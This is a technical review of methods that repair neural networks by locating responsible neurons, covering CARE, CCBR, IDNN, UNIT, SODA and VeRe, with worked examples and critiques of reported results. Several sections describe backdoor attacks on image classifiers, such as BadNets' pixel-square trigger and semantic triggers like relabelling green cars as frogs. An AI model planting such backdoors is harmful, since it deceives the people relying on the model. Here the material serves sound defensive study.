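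In the fairness task, neither measure matches the property that CARE is supposed to enforce. The property compares the rates of favourable predictions for two groups, such as women and men, while both measures compare a person's record with an altered copy. The two ideas are connected only if the protected feature is independent of all the others. Writing r for the other features, independence gives

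|P(Y = l | F = f1) − P(Y = l | F = f2)| ≤ P(N(f1, r) ≠ N(f2, r))

so a network whose predictions never change with the protected feature has no gap between groups. Bing Sun and colleagues assumed independent features when they sampled inputs.

Features in real data are often related. Suppose a network ignores gender and predicts a high income for everyone who works more than 40 hours a week. Changing the gender on a record never changes the prediction, so both of CARE's measures are zero and it would find nothing to repair. But if 60% of men and 40% of women work such hours, the rate of high-income predictions is 20 percentage points higher for men. CARE's sampled inputs would not reveal this gap.

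Scoring each neuron takes a separate batch of runs, so the total time grows in proportion to the number of neurons. Attribution patching avoids these separate runs by using gradients.

### Particle swarm optimization

CARE searches for new weights with particle swarm optimization, which imitates the movement of bird flocks and fish schools. *Particle swarm optimization* (Poli, Kennedy and Blackwell, 2007) dates the method to 1995. Each particle is a complete list of values for the weights under repair, so it represents one candidate network. The particles move through the space of possible weights, each drawn towards the best position it has found and the best found by any particle.

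Write w_i for the weights of particle i, v_i for its velocity, p_i for its own best weights so far, and p_g for the best weights that the whole swarm has found. In each round,

v_i ← ω·v_i + R(0, c1)·(p_i − w_i) + R(0, c2)·(p_g − w_i)

w_i ← w_i + v_i

R(0, c) is a random number between 0 and c. The constant ω controls how much of its previous velocity a particle keeps, and c1 and c2 control the pull towards the two best positions. Bing Sun and colleagues used 20 particles and set ω to 0.8 and both c1 and c2 to 0.41. With at most 100 rounds, a repair tries no more than about 2,000 candidate networks.

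For a single weight, suppose a particle is at 1.0 with a velocity of 0.1, its own best value is 0.9 and the swarm's best is 0.5. If the random numbers are 0.2 and 0.3, the new velocity is

0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × (0.9 − 1.0) + 0.3 × (0.5 − 1.0) = 0.08 − 0.02 − 0.15 = −0.09

and the weight moves to 0.91.

According to the paper, every particle starts at the network's original weights with zero velocity. Each particle would then already be at its own best position and the swarm's best position, so all three terms in the velocity equation would stay zero and no particle would ever move. The program that produced the results must therefore have spread the particles out in some way that the paper does not describe.

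Bing Sun and colleagues chose this method over genetic algorithms, which they consider inefficient in large search spaces, and over Markov chain Monte Carlo, a random sampling method that can converge slowly. A swarm also works without gradients. This is useful because the share of inputs that violate a property changes only when a prediction flips, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and ordinary gradient-based training cannot reduce it directly.

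### The trade-off between repair and accuracy

The search looks for the weights with the lowest value of

fitness = (1 − α)·(undesired behaviour) + α·(1 − accuracy)

The constant α, between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to accuracy relative to reducing undesired behaviour. At α = 0.8, the search accepts a loss of one percentage point of accuracy only if undesired behaviour falls by more than 4 points, since 0.8/0.2 = 4. At α = 0.1, it accepts a loss of up to 9 points of accuracy to reduce undesired behaviour by 1 point, but a loss that large would then fail the accuracy check in step 5.

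Accuracy measures only the share of answers that are right, so the formula does not directly reward CARE for keeping the repaired network's individual predictions close to the original's.

### The census example

The paper follows one repair, of the gender gap in the census network, from beginning to end. The network has five hidden layers and 139 neurons, and its gap was 1.30 percentage points, above the limit of 1 point.

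CARE generated 12,400 sample inputs and ran for 120 seconds to score the neurons. A few neurons scored much higher than the rest, including the 11th in the third hidden layer and the 3rd in the fifth. Bing Sun and colleagues inferred from this that changing only a few neurons could make the network fairer. CARE selected the top 10% (13 neurons) and searched over their weights with α = 0.8.

The search ended in the 17th round, after ten rounds without improvement. This does not quite fit the printed algorithm, which stops as soon as a candidate satisfies the property. The best candidate had not changed since about the seventh round, so if it passed the check at the end, it should have passed then. The gap fell to 0.70 points, and accuracy from 0.88 to 0.86. For every 1,000 people, the difference between the groups shrank by 6 favourable predictions, while the network made about 20 more mistakes.

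This exchange is consistent with α = 0.8 because the search was reducing the share of paired records with different predictions, not the gap between groups. To offset a loss of 2 accuracy points, that share must have fallen by roughly 8 points or more, assuming the search measured accuracy on the same data. Many of the original network's predictions evidently depended on gender, but some favoured women and others men, so they nearly cancelled out in the comparison of groups.

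### Results on nine networks

Bing Sun and colleagues tested CARE on three small networks for fairness, three image classifiers with backdoors and three ACAS Xu networks. Each repair took between 129 and 541 seconds on a computer with a dual-core processor and 8 gigabytes of memory. The fairness results were:

| Network and protected feature | Gap before (points) | Gap after (points) | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
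|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census, race | 4.31 | 1.19 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Census, age | 3.31 | 2.30 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Census, gender | 1.30 | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Credit, age | 6.59 | 0.05 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Credit, gender | 5.24 | 3.74 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Bank marketing, age | 5.44 | 0.28 | 0.92 | 0.91 |

The gap shrank by 61.9% on average, but the individual reductions ranged from under 30% to 99.2%. Only three of the six repairs meet the paper's own limit of 1 point, although the paper describes all six as successful. The gaps for census race, census age and credit gender remain above that limit, and the algorithm as printed would report that it could not repair these networks. All six gaps are within the more realistic limit of 5 points that the paper also mentions, but three were already within it before the repair.

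The credit network's perfect accuracy is suspicious. The dataset has only 1,000 records, and *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks*, by Ma, Wang and colleagues, used a network for the same data with an accuracy of 72.67%. A likely explanation is that Bing Sun and colleagues measured accuracy on training records, which a network can memorise. If so, we can learn little from the unchanged score of 1.0 about how the repair affects new applicants.

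The backdoor experiments followed the BadNets method, with a white 4 × 4 pixel square in the bottom right corner as the trigger. The attacks succeeded on more than 98% of images before repair and on fewer than 1% afterwards. In the traffic-sign network, which has 107,595 neurons, the success rate fell from 98.08% to zero, while accuracy fell from 96.57% to 96.54%. Accuracy fell by 0.4 percentage points in the handwritten-digit network and rose from 91.36% to 91.99% in the clothing network.

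The researchers measured the success rate by adding a reconstructed trigger to the test images instead of the real white square. A defender rarely knows the real trigger, so the researchers reconstructed it with Neural Cleanse, a technique that looks for an unusually small pattern that makes a network choose a particular class. They acknowledge that the reconstruction does not look exactly like the original. A repair could in principle stop the network from responding to the reconstruction while leaving some response to the real trigger, and this measurement would miss it. According to the paper, the search also used the testing set, so it may have fitted the repaired weights to the images that produced the final result.

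The ACAS Xu networks had to satisfy φ8 and φ2, described in the opening section, and φ7, which forbids strong turns when the vertical separation is large. For each network, the researchers collected 10,000 inputs that violated the property and 10,000 that the network handled correctly. After repair, 0.65% of the violations remained for φ8, none for φ2 and 0.01% for φ7. No correctly handled input became a violation.

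### Comparison with three other methods

Bing Sun and colleagues compared CARE with a different method for each task:

| Task | Method | Improvement | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | CARE | 61.9% | 1.7% |
| Fairness | DTMC | 45.1% | 2.2% |
| Backdoor | CARE | 99.9% | 1.5% |
| Backdoor | NNRepair | 19.3% | 5.9% |
| Safety | CARE | 99.6% | 0.15% |
| Safety | PRDNN | 97.4% | 0.01% |

Improvement is the average reduction in the unwanted behaviour, and cost is the loss of correct behaviour. DTMC, an earlier method from the same research group, learns a Markov chain from the network, uses it to find sensitive neurons and adjusts their weights. It is therefore the most similar of the three to CARE, and their results differ modestly. The comparison covers only six repairs of three networks, and the results vary widely between repairs.

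NNRepair locates faults from activation patterns and uses constraint solving to change a single layer. The comparison used two image classifiers from NNRepair's experiments, so CARE did not have the advantage of familiar networks. CARE's lead here is by far its largest. Bing Sun and colleagues argue that a fault may extend over several layers, in which case repairing one is not enough. But the two methods also differ in how they find the neurons and choose new weights, and the comparison does not show how much each difference contributed to CARE's lead.

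PRDNN treats repair as a linear programming problem, finding the best solution that satisfies a set of linear constraints. It removed slightly fewer violations than CARE and damaged less correct behaviour, though both methods were tested on inputs that CARE had generated. PRDNN hung until the researchers set up a machine with more disk space, and they later corrected a bug in their modifications for two of the three networks. CARE's 0.15% loss of correct behaviour does not appear in its main safety results, where correct behaviour is unaffected, and the paper does not explain the difference.

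None of these comparisons changes only how neurons are selected. Bing Sun and colleagues tested this separately by comparing CARE's selection with random and gradient-based selection, and a later section examines the results.

### The choice of β

CARE's score is defined using a value β that the paper never specifies. The README for the released code, which sunbingsmu published as *care*, gives no rule for β either. It lists the script for each backdoor and safety experiment and refers users to another toolkit for fairness.

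The choice can reverse the ranking. In the three-neuron network from the opening section, h1 causes every failure and h2 is harmless, and the output is y = 2·h1. Suppose again that 50 of 1,000 test inputs fail, so the average output without intervention is 0.1. The scores are:

| | β = 0 | β = 1 | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| h1, the cause | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| h2, harmless | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

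With β = 0, the harmless neuron ranks first. Forcing h1 to 0 removes the failure, which gives h1 the lowest possible score, but CARE selects the neurons with the highest scores. With β = 1, the ranking is correct.

*Neural Network Semantic Backdoor Detection and Mitigation* (Bing Sun, Jun Sun and colleagues, 2024), a later paper with the same lead author, fills part of the gap. It describes CARE's measure as an average over several sampled values of β, which researchers often draw from the neuron's range of possible values. This gives the right order in the table, but it can fail to distinguish a neuron that completely determines the failure from one that is irrelevant to it. Suppose that y = h for a neuron whose activations are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average of y is 0.5 without any intervention. Forcing h to many values between 0 and 1 and averaging the results also gives 0.5.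 Any intervention on a neuron with no effect on y gives 0.5 too, so the two neurons get the same score.

The reason is that this average is the baseline that Chattopadhyay and colleagues subtract, so CARE, as described, ranks neurons by the baseline itself. A neuron then scores highly if spreading its activation evenly over its range would make the failure worse. For a ReLU neuron that is usually inactive, this means switching it on more often, which may be why the ranking can still find useful neurons.

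Subtracting the network's ordinary average output would not by itself change the order, because that average is the same for every neuron. Taking the absolute value of the difference does change it. Suppose the average misbehaviour is 0.30 without intervention, and intervening on neurons A, B and C individually gives 0.45, 0.05 and 0.31. CARE ranks them A, C, B. Ranking by absolute difference gives B, A, C, because intervening on B removes most of the misbehaviour.

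The 2024 method, SODA, uses this absolute difference and replaces the fixed β with a shift from the neuron's normal activation:

|E[y] − E[y | do(h = a·h + b)]|

In the experiments, a and b were both 1, so each neuron's activation rose by 1. This was meant to find backdoors when the defender has only clean images. On clean inputs, h1 in the three-neuron network is always 0. If β comes from the values observed on those inputs, it is also 0, and h1 seems to have no effect. Adding 1 to h1 raises the output from 0 to 2, which reveals the neuron. CARE can miss such a neuron because Bing Sun and colleagues allow the backdoor score to use either clean or triggered inputs.

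A shift of 1 is arbitrary, though, because it is huge for a neuron whose activations never exceed 0.01 and negligible for one that usually outputs 100. In the SODA researchers' test on 14 networks with backdoors, their measure picked out 90.3% of the "guilty" neurons and 26.7% of the "benign" ones. They defined a guilty neuron as one with unusual activations on the attacker's images but not on clean ones. This definition is itself correlational, and h2 would meet it as easily as h1. The result shows that the measure can find neurons associated with a backdoor without using the trigger, but it does not show that those neurons cause the backdoor.

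### Repairing only the dense layers

In the image classifiers, CARE scored and changed only neurons in the dense (fully connected) layers. Bing Sun and colleagues left out the earlier convolutional layers because these tend to extract local features such as edges and textures. The traffic-sign network's total of 107,595 neurons is therefore a misleading measure of how far the method scales. Scoring that network took 80 seconds, less than for any of the fairness networks, which have fewer than 150 neurons each.

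The restriction also weakens the paper's objection to methods that repair a single layer. If a fault can lie anywhere in a network, it can lie in a convolutional layer. The traffic-sign network has six convolutional layers and two dense ones, so CARE excluded most of the network's layers.

SODA's experiments suggest that extending the analysis to early layers would be difficult. The researchers applied their causal measure at four depths in two image classifiers with backdoors. One network classified green cars as frogs, and the other classified cars in front of a striped wall as trucks. The researchers identified both backdoors from the last layer or another late layer, only the frog backdoor from a middle layer, and neither from an early layer. Analysing the frog network took 51 seconds at the last layer and almost ten hours at the early one. The researchers think early layers detect simple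 features that influence the output less. CARE's measure might behave differently, since these results concern SODA's measure and backdoor detection procedure, but both methods average the effect of forcing one neuron at a time.

Changing the dense layers can sometimes fix a fault that begins in an earlier layer. Every signal from the convolutional layers passes through the dense layers to reach the output, so new weights there may block the trigger's effect. The backdoor repairs could therefore have succeeded even if the fault was in layers that CARE never examined.

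### A different α for each repair

The researchers chose α separately for each repair, from 0.1 to 0.8, after looking at how different values affected the results. For the census network, a small α made predictions fairer but reduced accuracy too much, from 0.88 to 0.83 at α = 0.2. For the bank marketing network, the remaining fairness gap was 0.1 points at α = 0.1 and 3.68 points at α = 0.9, while accuracy rose above its original level once α exceeded 0.7. The backdoor and safety repairs were mostly less sensitive to α.

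Bing Sun and colleagues do not mention a separate dataset for choosing α. If they used the same data to choose α and to report the results, the published figures are somewhat optimistic, especially for fairness. Someone repairing a new network would have to run several searches to find a suitable α. This adds to the computation needed for the swarm search, which Vares and Johnson already list as one of CARE's main limitations, along with the trade-off against accuracy. Sun and colleagues left choosing α automatically for future work.

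### What sampled inputs can establish

One of their objections to retraining was that it does not guarantee the removal of unwanted behaviour. CARE does not guarantee this either. For φ8, the remaining violation rate of 0.65% means that about 65 of the 10,000 sampled inputs still violated the property after repair. For φ2, none did. If those 10,000 inputs had been a fresh random sample, that result would justify 95% confidence that the true rate among such inputs is below about 0.03%, because

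(1 − 0.0003)^10,000 ≈ 0.05

But the five inputs of an ACAS Xu network vary continuously, so even a violation rate far below 0.03% would leave infinitely many possible violations. Some could cluster in encounters that random sampling rarely produces. Ruling them out requires a proof over the whole range of inputs. Reluplex can provide such proofs for networks of this size, but the paper reports none for the repaired networks.

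The result of a sampled check also depends on where the samples come from. When Ma and colleagues ran CARE on other fairness networks, it reduced unfair predictions by 57% on the original datasets but by only 27% on inputs drawn from the whole input space.

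## Repair by counterfactual causes and by fixing a neuron's output

CARE ranks neurons by their average effect over many inputs, but an engineer investigating one failure, such as a single wrong turn by an aircraft controller, wants to know what caused that failure. Pearl treats these as different levels of causal question. In an example from Bing Sun and colleagues, whether aspirin will cure a headache is a question about an intervention, while whether it stopped a particular headache is a question about a counterfactual, meaning what would have happened to the same person without it. For a neural network, the engineer can answer the counterfactual question by running the same input again with a neuron changed.

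### When a neuron's value is an actual cause

The simplest test is to change one neuron and see whether the failure disappears. This test misses causes that back each other up, so Pearl and the computer scientist Joseph Halpern developed a more careful definition of an "actual cause". Lu, Ruchkin and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Repair of Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, state it as three conditions. Applied to neurons, it concerns a set C of neurons that had the values c on an input where the network failed. These values are an actual cause of the failure if:

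- **AC1 (fact):** the neurons really had the values c, and the network really failed.
- **AC2 (change under a contingency):** there are other values c′ for C, and values w for some set W of other neurons, such that (a) forcing C to c′ and W to w removes the failure, and (b) forcing C back to c while W stays at w restores it, even if the experimenter also holds any of the remaining neurons at their original values.
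- **AC3 (minimality):** no smaller part of C meets the first two conditions.

The set W is the contingency, and it can be empty. To see why the definition needs it, take a network that fails whenever h1 + h2 is at least 1, and an input on which h1, h2 and a third, irrelevant neuron h3 all equal 1:

| Forced values | h1 + h2 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | Fails |
| h1 = 0 | 1 | Fails |
| h2 = 0 | 1 | Fails |
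| h1 = 0 and h2 = 0 | 0 | Passes |

Neither h1 nor h2 passes the simple test, although together they produce the failure. With h2 held at 0 as a contingency, the failure depends entirely on h1, so h1 = 1 is an actual cause. By the same reasoning, so is h2 = 1. Part (b) of AC2 rules out h3. The network passes if h1, h2 and h3 are all 0, but returning h3 to 1 does not bring the failure back. AC3 rules out the pair {h1, h2} as a single cause because h1 alone meets the other conditions.

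An actual cause may therefore be a poor target for repair. Changing h1 alone leaves the network failing on this input, because h1 counts as a cause only under a contingency that did not occur. A repair has to change h1 and h2 together, or the method has to search only for causes with an empty contingency.

Applying the definition also takes a lot of computation. Each neuron can belong to C, to W or to neither, so a network with n neurons has 3ⁿ possible arrangements. CARE's census network has 139 neurons and so about 10⁶⁶ arrangements, not counting the choice of values to test. Lu and colleagues mention a solver for actual causes, but it handles only variables with finitely many values, and the models built for it describe events such as "the system is on autopilot".

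### One failure compared with an average

The two kinds of cause can differ, as the night-and-day example from the section on interventions shows. In that example, a neuron h raised the score for a wrong answer at night and lowered it by day, so its average causal effect was zero. Suppose the classifier errs when this score exceeds 0.6. On a night image with h = 1, the score is 0.9, and forcing h to 0 reduces it to 0.5. So h = 1 is an actual cause of this error, even though the neuron's average causal effect is zero.

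Conversely, a neuron may cause 99 failures out of 100 and have no influence on the last one. Its average effect over the failures is large, but that average does not help to explain the hundredth failure.

Actual causation can miss a neuron with a large effect because it depends on whether the output crosses a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.60. Forcing one neuron to 0 reduces the wrong score from 0.90 to 0.61, while forcing another to 0 on a different image reduces it from 0.62 to 0.59. With an empty contingency, only the second neuron counts as a cause, although the first has nearly ten times the effect.

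Averaging over inputs has a practical advantage for repair because all inputs share the same weights. Each failure can have a different actual cause, and a change that removes one cause may create failures on other inputs. A method that starts from individual failures must still combine its findings into one change and test it on other inputs.

### Counterfactual causality-based repair

Fang Liu, Xiaofu Du, Hao Ding and Junyan Qian applied counterfactuals to neurons in 2024 with a method called counterfactual causality-based repair (CCBR). As Vares and Johnson describe it, CCBR models the network as a "counterfactual structural causal model" and has two stages. Counterfactual tracing first finds the faulty neurons by working back from a failure to those whose values would have had to differ to prevent it. The optimization algorithm NSGA-III then adjusts them.

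NSGA-III is a genetic algorithm that keeps a population of candidate solutions, combines and mutates them, and carries the best into the next round. CARE's search uses α to combine undesired behaviour and inaccuracy into one score, whereas NSGA-III keeps the objectives separate. One candidate "dominates" another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one, and the algorithm favours candidates that nothing dominates. It also keeps the candidates spread out, so the user gets a range of compromises between the objectives.

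Consider four possible repairs:

| Repair | Undesired behaviour | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 10% |
| B | 6% | 6% |
| C | 10% | 0% |
| D | 7% | 8% |

B dominates D, so NSGA-III would discard D and keep the others. CARE's formula would never select B, even for a user who wants a moderate result on both measures and tries every α. In percentage points, A scores 10α, C scores 10(1 − α) and B scores 6. For any α, either A or C scores 5 or less, which beats B.

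With separate objectives, the user must still pick one repair from the final set, but does so after seeing the options. One search also replaces the several runs that CARE needs to find a suitable α. Vares and Johnson credit CCBR with improving fairness and security properties. They list its computational complexity and a loss of accuracy in some cases as limitations, and consider its use on larger networks uncertain.

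### Causes in a controller's behaviour

Lu and colleagues look for actual causes outside the network's neurons. They study cyber-physical systems, in which software controls a physical process, and treat the learned controller as a black box. Their reasons are that a network has a great many continuous weights, that learned components differ widely in structure, and that a supplier may keep the internals secret. But an engineer can still record which output the controller gives for each input. The method requires an accurate, deterministic simulator of the whole system and has three main steps:

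1. Divide the inputs and outputs into cells, and make the cells smaller until a table that assigns one output cell to each input cell reproduces the original failure.
2. Draw complete tables at random until one makes the simulated system succeed.
3. Move the successful table back towards the original in small steps, and keep each step that does not bring the failure back.

The outputs that still differ from the original at the end are the reported cause, and the new table is the repair.

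One test of the method used mountain car, a standard control problem. A car starts at rest in a valley and has to reach the top of the hill on its right in fewer than 110 time steps. It lacks the power to drive straight up, so it must first climb the hill on the left to gain momentum. The controller was a small neural network that received the car's position and velocity and chose a force between −1 and 1, but it did not get the car to the top in time.

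Lu and colleagues divided position into 18 intervals, velocity into 14, and force into 20. Position and velocity together gave 252 input cells, so there are 20²⁵² possible tables, or about 10³²⁸. Random sampling found three that worked. After the third step, one of them still differed from the original controller in 153 of the 252 cells. All three reached the target when used in place of the controller in the simulator. For one table, the third step took 9,149 seconds, or 4,965 seconds with a binary search instead of single steps. The simulator accounted for almost all of this time.

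In the earlier example, h1 was an actual cause, but changing it alone did not help. Lu and colleagues avoid this problem because their contingency is empty, so changing any cause their method finds is enough to make the simulated system succeed. This guarantee covers only the starting position they simulated, and they acknowledge that the repaired car might fail from other positions.

The proof that the cause is minimal is less convincing. The controller makes one decision per time step, so the car can pass through at most 110 cells before the deadline. At least 43 of the 153 changed cells therefore have no effect on the repaired run, and restoring their original outputs would not undo the repair. The third step probably misses these changes because it tests them one at a time. A change can be necessary when the algorithm tests it and become irrelevant after a later step sends the car along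 a different path.

The method also makes a statement when the random search fails. After N failed tables, the engineer can be confident that at most a fraction p of all tables would succeed, where

N = (1/p − 1)·z²

and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For p = 0.001, N is 3,838. Lu and colleagues interpret such a result as evidence that the cause lies elsewhere, perhaps in the environment or another component. But 0.1% of 10³²⁸ tables is still 10³²⁵ tables, any of which might have been a repair. They recognise this weakness and suggest a search that uses knowledge of the task.

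The repair is also incomplete for a neural network because it specifies the controller's outputs but not the weights that would produce them. The engineer has to install the table itself or train a network to imitate it.

### When the intervention is the repair

Other methods search for neurons and then leave the intervention in place. IDNN, a debugging framework from 2024, looks for a minimal set of critical neurons that it can "freeze" to eliminate the unwanted behaviour. Its developers tested it on backdoors, unfairness and weak classes (categories that a network recognises poorly), using five benchmark datasets. They reported that freezing a very small number of neurons outperformed existing methods and required much less computation than retraining or searching for new weights. Xinyu Sun and colleagues later used IDNN's neuron scores as a baseline for SHARPEN.

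The set of neurons IDNN looks for resembles an actual cause with an empty contingency. It is sufficient to remove the failure and contains nothing unnecessary. But IDNN looks for a single set that works across many inputs, as a repair must.

An engineer can fix a neuron's output in the finished network without special software. Suppose a unit in the next layer computes f(w·h + r + b), where h is the fixed neuron's output, w is the weight on that output, r is the contribution of the other neurons and b is the bias. If h always equals c, then w·h is the constant w·c, so the engineer can add w·c to the bias of each such unit and delete the neuron. The result gives exactly the same outputs as the network in the experiment.

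Freezing a neuron's output during the experiment makes the same change that is later deployed, so the experiment measures the benefit and damage of the repair itself. This holds only if the experimenter freezes the whole set of neurons at once, since the effects of neurons tested separately may not add up. CARE instead searches for new weights that it did not test during the ranking. A high score indicates that a neuron has influence, but not that good replacement weights exist.

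### Scaling the neurons behind fabricated citations

In *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026) directly changed neuron outputs in a language model. Models often invent details when they write academic references from memory. The researchers checked about 108,000 references from nine models and found that when a model had to produce 15 references at once, it got the authors right less than 14% of the time. They then looked for the neurons responsible in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which has 1,769,472 neurons of the type they studied.

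They chose the neurons by correlation. For each neuron, they computed the size of its contribution relative to the output of its whole layer:

contribution = |a| × ‖w‖ / ‖y‖

Here a is the neuron's activation, w is its outgoing weights, y is the layer's output and ‖·‖ is the length of a vector. They trained a classifier to predict errors from these contributions, with a penalty that set most of its coefficients to zero. They repeated this on 20 random subsamples and kept the neurons that the classifier selected more than 60% of the time and associated with more errors. This gave a separate set for each part of a reference, from 30 neurons for the DOI (the identifier of a publication) to 224 for the title.

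The intervention came afterwards. While the model wrote new references, the researchers multiplied the activations of the chosen neurons by a factor β. A factor of 0 removes the neuron's contribution, 0.5 halves it and 4 quadruples it. For comparison, they set equally large random sets of neurons to zero in five trials. The table gives the percentage of correct entries when they altered the neurons selected for that part of the reference:

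| Part | Unaltered | β = 0 | β = 0.5 | β = 4 | Random neurons, β = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title | 76.3 | 82.8 | 76.5 | 4.7 | 59.9 |
| Authors | 17.5 | 23.7 | 24.2 | 8.5 | 15.3 |
| Year | 48.5 | 46.5 | 44.3 | 27.7 | 40.8 |
| Venue | 41.2 | 35.1 | 41.1 | 31.6 | 35.2 |
| DOI | 54.6 | 55.2 | 57.3 | 38.1 | 49.1 |

Removing the selected neurons improved results for titles and authors by about 6 points each. It barely changed results for DOIs and worsened them for years and venues, so the abstract's claim that suppression improves performance across fields is too strong. Each condition used only about 100 references, so 6 points is about six references, and the automatic checker disagreed with human experts on 7% of a sample of labels. Gains of this size could be due to chance.

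Removing the selected sets gave better results than removing random neurons on four of the five parts, but much of this difference arose because removing random neurons lowered accuracy. For years, accuracy was 46.5% after removing the selected neurons and 40.8% after removing random ones, but the unaltered model, which a repair has to beat, reached 48.5%. Oddly, removing at most a few hundred random neurons, out of nearly 1.8 million, reduced title accuracy by 16 points, and the paper does not explain why.

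Chen and colleagues regard amplification as their clearest causal evidence. When they quadrupled the neurons corresponding to each of the five parts, accuracy for that part fell every time (p = 0.031). This is the smallest p-value this one-sided test can give with five pairs, so it reflects the consistent direction of the changes, not their size. They ran no random comparison for amplification. Quadrupling the title neurons reduced accuracy to zero for authors and 2.4% for DOIs, which looks more like a general breakdown than a specific increase in invented titles. The DOI neurons give better evidence of a specific effect, since quadrupling them reduced accuracy for DOIs but improved it for every other part.

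The experiment tests the repair that a user would deploy, because multiplying a neuron's activation by β has the same effect as multiplying all its outgoing weights by β. An engineer could therefore make the repair permanent by scaling those weights.

### What a constant output removes

A neuron that contributes to a failure may also do useful work, and a constant output removes both. If the next layer receives the neuron's output through a weight w, freezing the neuron at c changes that layer's incoming signal. On clean inputs, the average squared change is

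w² × [Var(h) + (E[h] − c)²]

where E[h] and Var(h) are the mean and variance of the neuron's normal activation. The earlier neuron that outputs 4 or 6 equally often has a variance of 1, so freezing it at its mean of 5 gives an average squared change of w² and freezing it at 0 gives 26w². A good constant reduces the damage, but no constant can restore the neuron's ability to distinguish the two groups of inputs.

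In the citation experiment, for example, removing the neurons selected for author errors raised accuracy on authors from 17.5% to 23.7% but lowered accuracy on titles from 76.3% to 69.1%. The drop for titles is as uncertain as the gain for authors, but it is at least as large.

Attackers can exploit this overlap. In *UNIT*, Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2024) point out that advanced attacks tend to hide a backdoor in neurons that mainly process normal features. Freezing these neurons may remove the backdoor but greatly reduce accuracy. UNIT instead caps each neuron's activation. It tightens the caps gradually, using accuracy on a few clean examples to control how much performance the network loses.

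Suppose a neuron outputs between 0 and 2 on clean inputs and 10 when a trigger is present. Capping the output at 2 removes most of the trigger's signal and leaves every clean activation unchanged, while freezing the neuron at 0 also removes the useful variation between 0 and 2. But a cap works only if the trigger produces unusually large activations. If the trigger sets the neuron to 1.5, any cap low enough to suppress it also lowers some clean activations.

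Changing individual weights can be more selective than fixing a neuron's output. Suppose a neuron h feeds both a failure y = 2h and a useful output z = h. Freezing h at 0 sets both outputs to 0, so the useful one is lost too. Changing the weight between h and y from 2 to 0 removes the failure and preserves z. This is a reason to use interventions to find the neurons and then adjust their weights, even though the final change differs from the one the experimenter tested.

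### SODA and semantic backdoors

SODA, the 2024 method by Bing Sun and colleagues, takes this approach. It targets semantic backdoors, whose triggers are natural features instead of added marks. An attacker might relabel all the green cars in the training data as frogs without altering any image. Since green cars are rare, the network's overall accuracy hardly changes. In one experiment, a network that recognised handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds was 98.2% accurate but classified 98.3% of the 8s on a blue background as 3s.

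Since the defender does not know the trigger, SODA first looks for the attacker's target class. It measures each neuron's causal effect on every class by raising the neuron's activation by 1. For each class, it then correlates the neurons' effects on that class with their average effects on the other classes. The correlation was 0.45 for the digit 3 and between 0.60 and 0.74 for the other digits, so 3 was the suspected target. Among clean images of the other digits, 8s had the highest score for 3, so SODA identified 8 as the victim class.

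To reconstruct the trigger, SODA takes a clean image of an 8 and adjusts its pixels to raise the network's score for 3. It then retrains only the weights on paths through the responsible neurons. It uses about 100 reconstructed images and a set of clean images 5% as large as the training data, and minimises

L = L1 − α·L2

L1 is the usual classification loss, which is low when the network labels clean and reconstructed images correctly. L2 is the loss for labelling the reconstructed images as the attacker's target, so subtracting it trains the network not to give them that label. After five rounds of training, the attack success rate was zero and accuracy was 97.5%.

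The full test covered 21 networks, 14 of which had backdoors. SODA identified all 14 pairs of victim and target classes and raised no false alarm on the seven clean networks. Repair reduced the average attack success rate from 97.2% to zero. It also lowered accuracy by about 2 points, with a largest loss of 4.9 points.

The results of these experiments depended heavily on the type of intervention. When the researchers removed each neuron instead of raising its activation, they identified only three of the 14 backdoors and wrongly flagged one clean network. They attribute this to neurons that are inactive on clean images, where removing them changes nothing.

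The researchers also tested ANP, which prunes sensitive neurons and so changes their output directly. Pruning did not change the attack success rate in five of the 14 networks. In a network that recognised sign language, it removed the backdoor but reduced accuracy by 18.7 points, whereas SODA reduced it by 2.4 points. ANP also selects neurons differently from SODA, so these results cannot show whether the selection or the pruning makes it weaker.

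It is also unknown how much the causal ranking contributes to SODA's success. Retraining on correctly labeled images that resemble the attack might remove a backdoor even if the defender chose the weights to retrain at random. The researchers did not test this by retraining an equal number of randomly chosen neurons with the same images.

Some of the zero success rates also seem to rest on very few images. All the changes reported for the two green-car networks are multiples of one seventh, to within rounding, which suggests a test set of about seven green cars. If a repaired network classifies seven out of seven correctly, the true attack success rate could still be as high as 35% at 95% confidence, because

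(1 − 0.35)⁷ ≈ 0.05

Small test sets are hard to avoid with semantic backdoors, since the attacker chooses features that are rare.

### Bounds on what a neuron could correct

Every intervention described so far tests only particular values. Setting a neuron to 3 might correct the output even if setting it to 0 or 5 does not. VeRe, a repair method from 2024, uses formal verification techniques to calculate bounds on the network's output as a neuron varies over a range. It uses these bounds to estimate how far changing that neuron could correct the output, then optimises the parameters of the neurons that seem most promising.

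The simplest bounds come from interval arithmetic, which Ma and colleagues explain in their work on fairness repair. This method calculates each neuron's lower and upper limits from the limits in the layer before it. If a lies between 0 and 4, then 0.5a − 3 lies between −3 and −1. Suppose this quantity is the score of the correct answer minus the score of the wrong one, so the network is right only when it is positive. Its upper limit is −1, which proves that no value of a in this range can correct the failure, something no finite number of tests could establish.

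The proof works in only one direction. Let two units both copy a neuron h, so that a = h and b = h, and let the difference between the scores be

a − b − 1

The difference is −1 whatever h is, because a and b always cancel. For h between 0 and 4, though, interval arithmetic gives an upper limit of 4 − 0 − 1 = 3, which wrongly suggests that changing h could correct the output. Ma and colleagues explain that interval bounds are usually conservative in this way because the calculation treats neurons as if they varied independently. Linear bounds, which VeRe uses, are often tighter because they keep track of how each neuron depends on earlier ones. In this example they would treat a and b as copies of h and give the exact answer. They still lose precision at ReLU units that could be either active or inactive, where a straight line has to approximate a bent one.

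Sound bounds can therefore rule out a neuron with certainty, for the inputs and range of values they cover. A favourable bound shows only that a correction has not been ruled out. If a method ranks neurons by how favourable their bounds are, a loose bound can make a useless neuron rank too high.

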